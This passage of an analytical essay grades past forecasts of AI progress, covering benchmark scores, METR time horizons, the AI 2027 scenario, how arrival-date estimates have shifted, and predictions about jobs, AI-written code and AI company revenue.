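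AI revenue is still useful as an early warning. If it keeps growing several-fold a year after reaching a few trillion dollars, it will be hard to argue for a long adoption lag. If it levels off at a few hundred billion while test scores keep rising, the case for a long lag will be much stronger.

### One capability date with two lags

80,000 Hours expects a digital worker that can do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. Suppose it arrives in 2031, and that once firms have fully adopted it, output is double what it would have been without it and AI does 30% of today's jobs. In the fast case, firms adopt it steadily over six years, so the average lag is three years. In the slow case, they adopt it steadily over 40 years, so the average lag is 20 years, which is at the short end of the range for electrification.

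| | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway point | 2034 | 2051 |
| Extra growth per year | 12% | 1.7% |
| Share of today's jobs replaced per year | 5% | 0.75% |

The difference between the two lags moves the halfway point by 17 years, more than most disagreements about the capability date would. It also changes the kind of disruption. If careers last about 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. If AI replaced 0.75% of jobs a year, employers could eliminate those jobs without mass unemployment by leaving some retirees' positions unfilled. At 5% a year, retirements would cover only half the losses, and millions of people would have to find new kinds of work at the same time.

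Adding 1.7 points to normal US growth of about 2% gives 3.7%, close to the 3.5% that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect even with very capable AI. Slow adoption could therefore explain their forecast, even if they don't doubt the technology. Even in the fast case, growth stays below the 30% a year that counts as explosive. Reaching that rate would take a larger final gain, such as one from AI that also did physical work and research.

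Neither lag applies to young workers in exposed occupations. If AI caused even part of their 19% shortfall, that form of disruption began years before the 2031 date.

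## How past forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be graded yet because their dates are still in the future. A forecast can be graded if it names something measurable and its deadline has passed, as with a prediction that AI will score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. A median date of 2047 can't be graded now, and even in 2047 it would provide little evidence of the forecaster's skill, because a good forecaster expects the event to come after the median half the time.

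Graders learn more from forecasts stated as probabilities. A common measure, the *Brier score*, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that happened scores 0.01, one who gave it 10% scores 0.81, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over many forecasts, graders can also check whether someone is *calibrated*, so that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting has too few settled questions to check this. The results so far are therefore better evidence of the direction of past errors than of which forecasters to trust.

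### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their first set of predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual |
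|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but not the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by then.

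How accurate the forecast looked also depended heavily on the deadline. Researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) puts the previous record at 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier. When scores move in jumps, accuracy at a single deadline is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

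Forecasters did better the following year. The actual MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th, both well inside the range he expected. The crowd on the forecasting platform Metaculus did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gathered forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

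| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, close to the worst possible. The same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one or two large surprises than as four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

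The forecasters expected direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air to reach at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but it reached only 0.01 million, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly, but it would not have predicted the jump in scores on the MATH benchmark.

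AI researchers were surprised as well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a few months before ChatGPT came out, researchers in AI Impacts' mid-2022 survey thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay.

By 2025, forecasts of benchmark scores had become much more accurate. In the AI 2025 survey, 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

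| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one, for SWE-bench, was too high. The size of the SWE-bench error relative to the expected gain depends on the starting point. Forecasters expected the top score to rise 33 points from 55%, and it rose 26. But OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 71.7% soon after the survey opened. From there, the forecast implied a further rise of 16 points, and the record rose only nine. On Cybench, some people had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

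Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They forecast benchmark scores well, but respondents who expected it later did just as well. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions also had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, so a good record on benchmarks is weak evidence that a forecaster's arrival date is right.

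### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, and most of its questions can't be settled until the year ends. One question is about the doubling time of METR's time horizons. A prediction market on the same question, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, had a median of about 3.9 months early in the year and gave only a 5% chance to a doubling time above seven months. The latest reported figure, 3.6 months, is close to that median.

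The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was too cautious about the level of the horizon. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, its experts predicted that the longest 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and its superforecasters predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four-fifths of the rise the experts expected by December had happened before the survey closed. Anthropic had announced the model in early April, so the forecasters could have known that a strong result might be coming.

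Progress in mathematics has been a bigger surprise. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, or about 4% a year if spread evenly. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, with Claude in November 2026. The experts thought the event more likely than not, so their error was in the timing.

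In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions about specific tasks, giving five an 80% chance of happening that year and the other five a 20% chance. If Cotra was calibrated, about four of the first group and one of the second should come true by the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports where they stood on 13 August.

- Two of the likelier five had clearly happened. AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. A third, making a simple visual novel, probably had.
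- One of the less likely five had arguably happened. AI had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but readers doubted that it could write a publishable paper about them by itself.
- Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. With four and a half months of the year left, the number of milestones reached was already close to what the stated probabilities implied for the whole year, so the predictions were somewhat too cautious but not badly wrong. Cotra also noted that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

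The error was larger for time horizons. Cotra had expected a horizon of 24 hours by December, but GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours in September. By early March, Cotra had guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

### METR's trend line

The table extends METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in early 2025, and compares the projection with later measurements.

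| Model | Released | Horizon on the original trend | Measured horizon | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.9 hours | about 12 hours | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6 hours | about 40 hours | 19 |

The last two measurements come from newer sets of tasks and are much less certain. METR first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and then corrected a mistake in its calculation, according to Metavert. But the gap between the measurements and the original trend has grown too wide for measurement error to explain easily. If Astra's true horizon were only half as long as measured, the model would still be a year ahead of that trend.

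Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from Astra's 40-hour time horizon, AI would reach them in late 2027 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The forecast isn't due yet, but it will probably turn out too slow.

The original paper contained a hint of this, finding that o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would explain. METR had also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, though *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six models supported that estimate. Extending those rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives horizons of 13 to 70 hours by September 2026, a range that includes Astra's. METR's main forecast relied on the longer series, which is normally safer, but in this case the six recent models gave a more accurate forecast.

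### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress through 2027, when it takes over AI research and then far surpasses people. Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the main outline follows what the authors thought most likely, but they had to fill it in with details that were each improbable. For example, they put the chance of AI developing the particular goals it has in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%. Counting how many details came true would therefore be a poor way to grade the scenario.

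The authors measure how fast the world is moving along the scenario's path instead. A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, the scenario had leading AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the pace on this measure was about a third.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. The measures they combined varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise.

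The overall figure depends on how these measures are weighted. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first to stop that subject from dominating. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also reports a plain average of 75% and a median of 84% across all the predictions. Grouping them is sensible, but another careful grader could have reported a pace almost 20 points higher from the same facts.

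Further confusion came from an error in the project's chart of future time horizons, whose curve did not match its forecasting model's output. Horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace shown by that curve, and at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which AI overtakes human programmers in March 2027, as in the scenario. The second figure is a better test of what the authors believed, but readers in 2025 had seen only the first curve.

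If the world kept to 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication, and at that pace 21 months of the scenario would take 32 (21 / 0.65), ending in December 2027. Lifland and colleagues later raised their estimate of the pace, to about 75% in a preliminary July update and then to a range of 70–90% in August. The estimate rose partly because they stopped grading the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench.

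In November 2026 the authors judged, based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This seems to contradict the August figure, because a pace of 75% would put the world about five months behind by then, where the scenario was 14 months after publication rather than 19. The two measures are about ten months apart.

Both can be right, because one averages many kinds of progress and the other tracks only how much AI speeds up AI research. A company's research can accelerate before its products, revenue and valuation reflect it. But as recently as August, AI's help with research was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. Either progress really jumped or one of the two estimates was badly off, which is possible given how uncertain the evidence from Anthropic is.

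The scenario was less accurate about politics and public opinion. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the top US companies were at most two months apart. By August the authors thought their biggest error was their forecast of how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

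### How arrival dates have moved

No one can check the forecast arrival dates for human-level AI yet, but past changes in them show how stable they are. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' median dates changed as follows.

| Survey | Machines do every task | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward by 13 years in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also covered more publication venues than the first, so some of the change since 2016 may reflect who answered. On Metaculus, forecasts based on capability thresholds went from about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues argue that a shift in the same direction across several methods strengthens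 the signal, but this is true only to a degree, because forecasters read the same news and often one another's forecasts.

The longest individual records come from two *AI 2027* co-authors. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in April 2026.

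| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The early dates are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for example, was inferred from a 30% chance by 2040. Between April and November 2025, Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035. A year after that, the whole group gave this milestone at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028 if no one deliberately slowed progress.

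Several newspapers overstated the 2025 delay by comparing the authors' old mode, the single year they thought most likely, with their new median. They reported the whole difference as a change of mind. The old mode was roughly 2027, the year in the scenario, but the medians at publication were 2028 and 2031. A forecaster who thinks AI might come soon but could also take decades will have a median well after the mode.

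Forecasters should respond to evidence, even if that means revising their dates often. A long run of revisions in one direction is more worrying, because someone who expects the next revision to bring the date forward should bring it forward now. Kokotajlo's dates only got earlier from 2018 to 2022, as did Lifland's from 2021 to April 2025, which suggests that both were slow to accept the evidence. Since then, their dates have moved both earlier and later.

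A forecast date can also move later without any sign of slower progress. If a forecaster gives human-level AI a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without human-level AI. A median that stays at 2027 for two years, as Kokotajlo's did, therefore means the forecaster has become more confident that it will come soon.

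### Jobs, code and revenue

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. When the first of those decades ended in 2023, US unemployment was below 4%.

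The estimate concerned what computers would be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs, so this doesn't refute it. But almost no outcome could, because the period was vague and "at risk" has no agreed test. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to judge. They gave software developers only about a 4% chance of automation, though writing code is now one of the things AI does best.

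In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His mistake was to treat one task as the whole job. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and take responsibility for a diagnosis, so even perfect image reading would not have made their training useless.

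In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The filing doesn't show when the share first passed 90%, but for Anthropic the first part of the prediction came true at most about a year late. The company's figure is no evidence about programmers in general, because few firms use AI as heavily as one that builds it. Anthropic also still employs its engineers, mostly to direct and review the AI's work.

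Revenue, by contrast, grew faster than forecasters expected. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data for OpenAI, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. But most of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, whereas it grew almost fivefold. Tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

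The same people overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They did better on dangerous capabilities, giving a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, which it did. They gave only a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high for biological and similar weapons, which also happened. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so no one could score the forecast for it.

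Anthropic has also predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this prediction to be clearly wrong by the middle of that year, and criticizes Anthropic for never giving a clear probability. Some of the company's statements suggest a probability above 50%, while others suggest less confidence.

Redwood's counter-forecast is that by early 2027 AI will succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a research engineer at an AI company a full day. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed that level on METR's tasks by February 2026, but agents completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate to them. A grader could therefore call the forecast too slow or still unfulfilled, depending on whose tasks count.

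### Which way the errors lean

Forecasters have underestimated test scores more often than they have overestimated them. The largest misses, on MATH in 2022, the Olympiad in 2025 and time horizons in 2026, were all underestimates. But models improved more slowly than expected at recognising altered images, and both the AI 2025 survey and *AI 2027* overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasters should therefore leave plenty of room for fast progress on tests, though the tendency is too weak to justify adding a fixed correction to every forecast.

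Claims about effects on jobs have more often been too early. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive at the rate optimists about AI progress expect, but useful at the slower rate sceptics expect. The main evidence against this is AI revenue, which grew faster than even people who expected human-level AI soon had predicted. One explanation is that firms can buy AI much faster than they can change how they work, so their spending on it could double in a year while their staff numbers barely changed.

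A good record of forecasting AI test scores won't settle disagreements about AI's economic effects. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about these effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expect different rates of AI progress. Few forecasts of what such AI would do to the economy have been precise enough to grade.

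The examples are also a biased sample. People remember Hinton's remark because it was striking and wrong, while hardly anyone records the cautious predictions about radiology that came true. Benchmarks may bias the sample in the opposite direction, because researchers design new tests to be hard for current models, and the tests that stay in use are often those on which models then improve. The forecasters are also self-selected. Most respondents to the AI 2025 survey came from AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, so their accuracy doesn't show how well AI researchers in general would have done. Steinhardt suspected in 2022 that most researchers would have done even worse than the contest's forecasters, but they had left no predictions to check.

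Many forecasters also grade their own forecasts. The *AI 2027* team chose which of its predictions to count and how to weight them. Cotra scored the ten predictions for 2026 with help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the AI models whose progress was being assessed. Lifland took part in the AI 2025 survey but also decided how its questions resolved and how to score them, and for that reason stayed anonymous on the leaderboard.

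These self-graded results still have some value, because Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of every prediction and outcome, and their first grade was unflattering. Self-grading does the most harm when the grader has to make a judgement, such as whether AI can write a "decent" game or how much it speeds up research. Forecasters can reduce that harm by fixing the wording, the data source and the weights in advance, and by naming someone else to decide. Much of the evidence needed to grade the forecasts that now matter most, such as the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, will be held by AI companies, and an independent grader can see it only if those companies agree.
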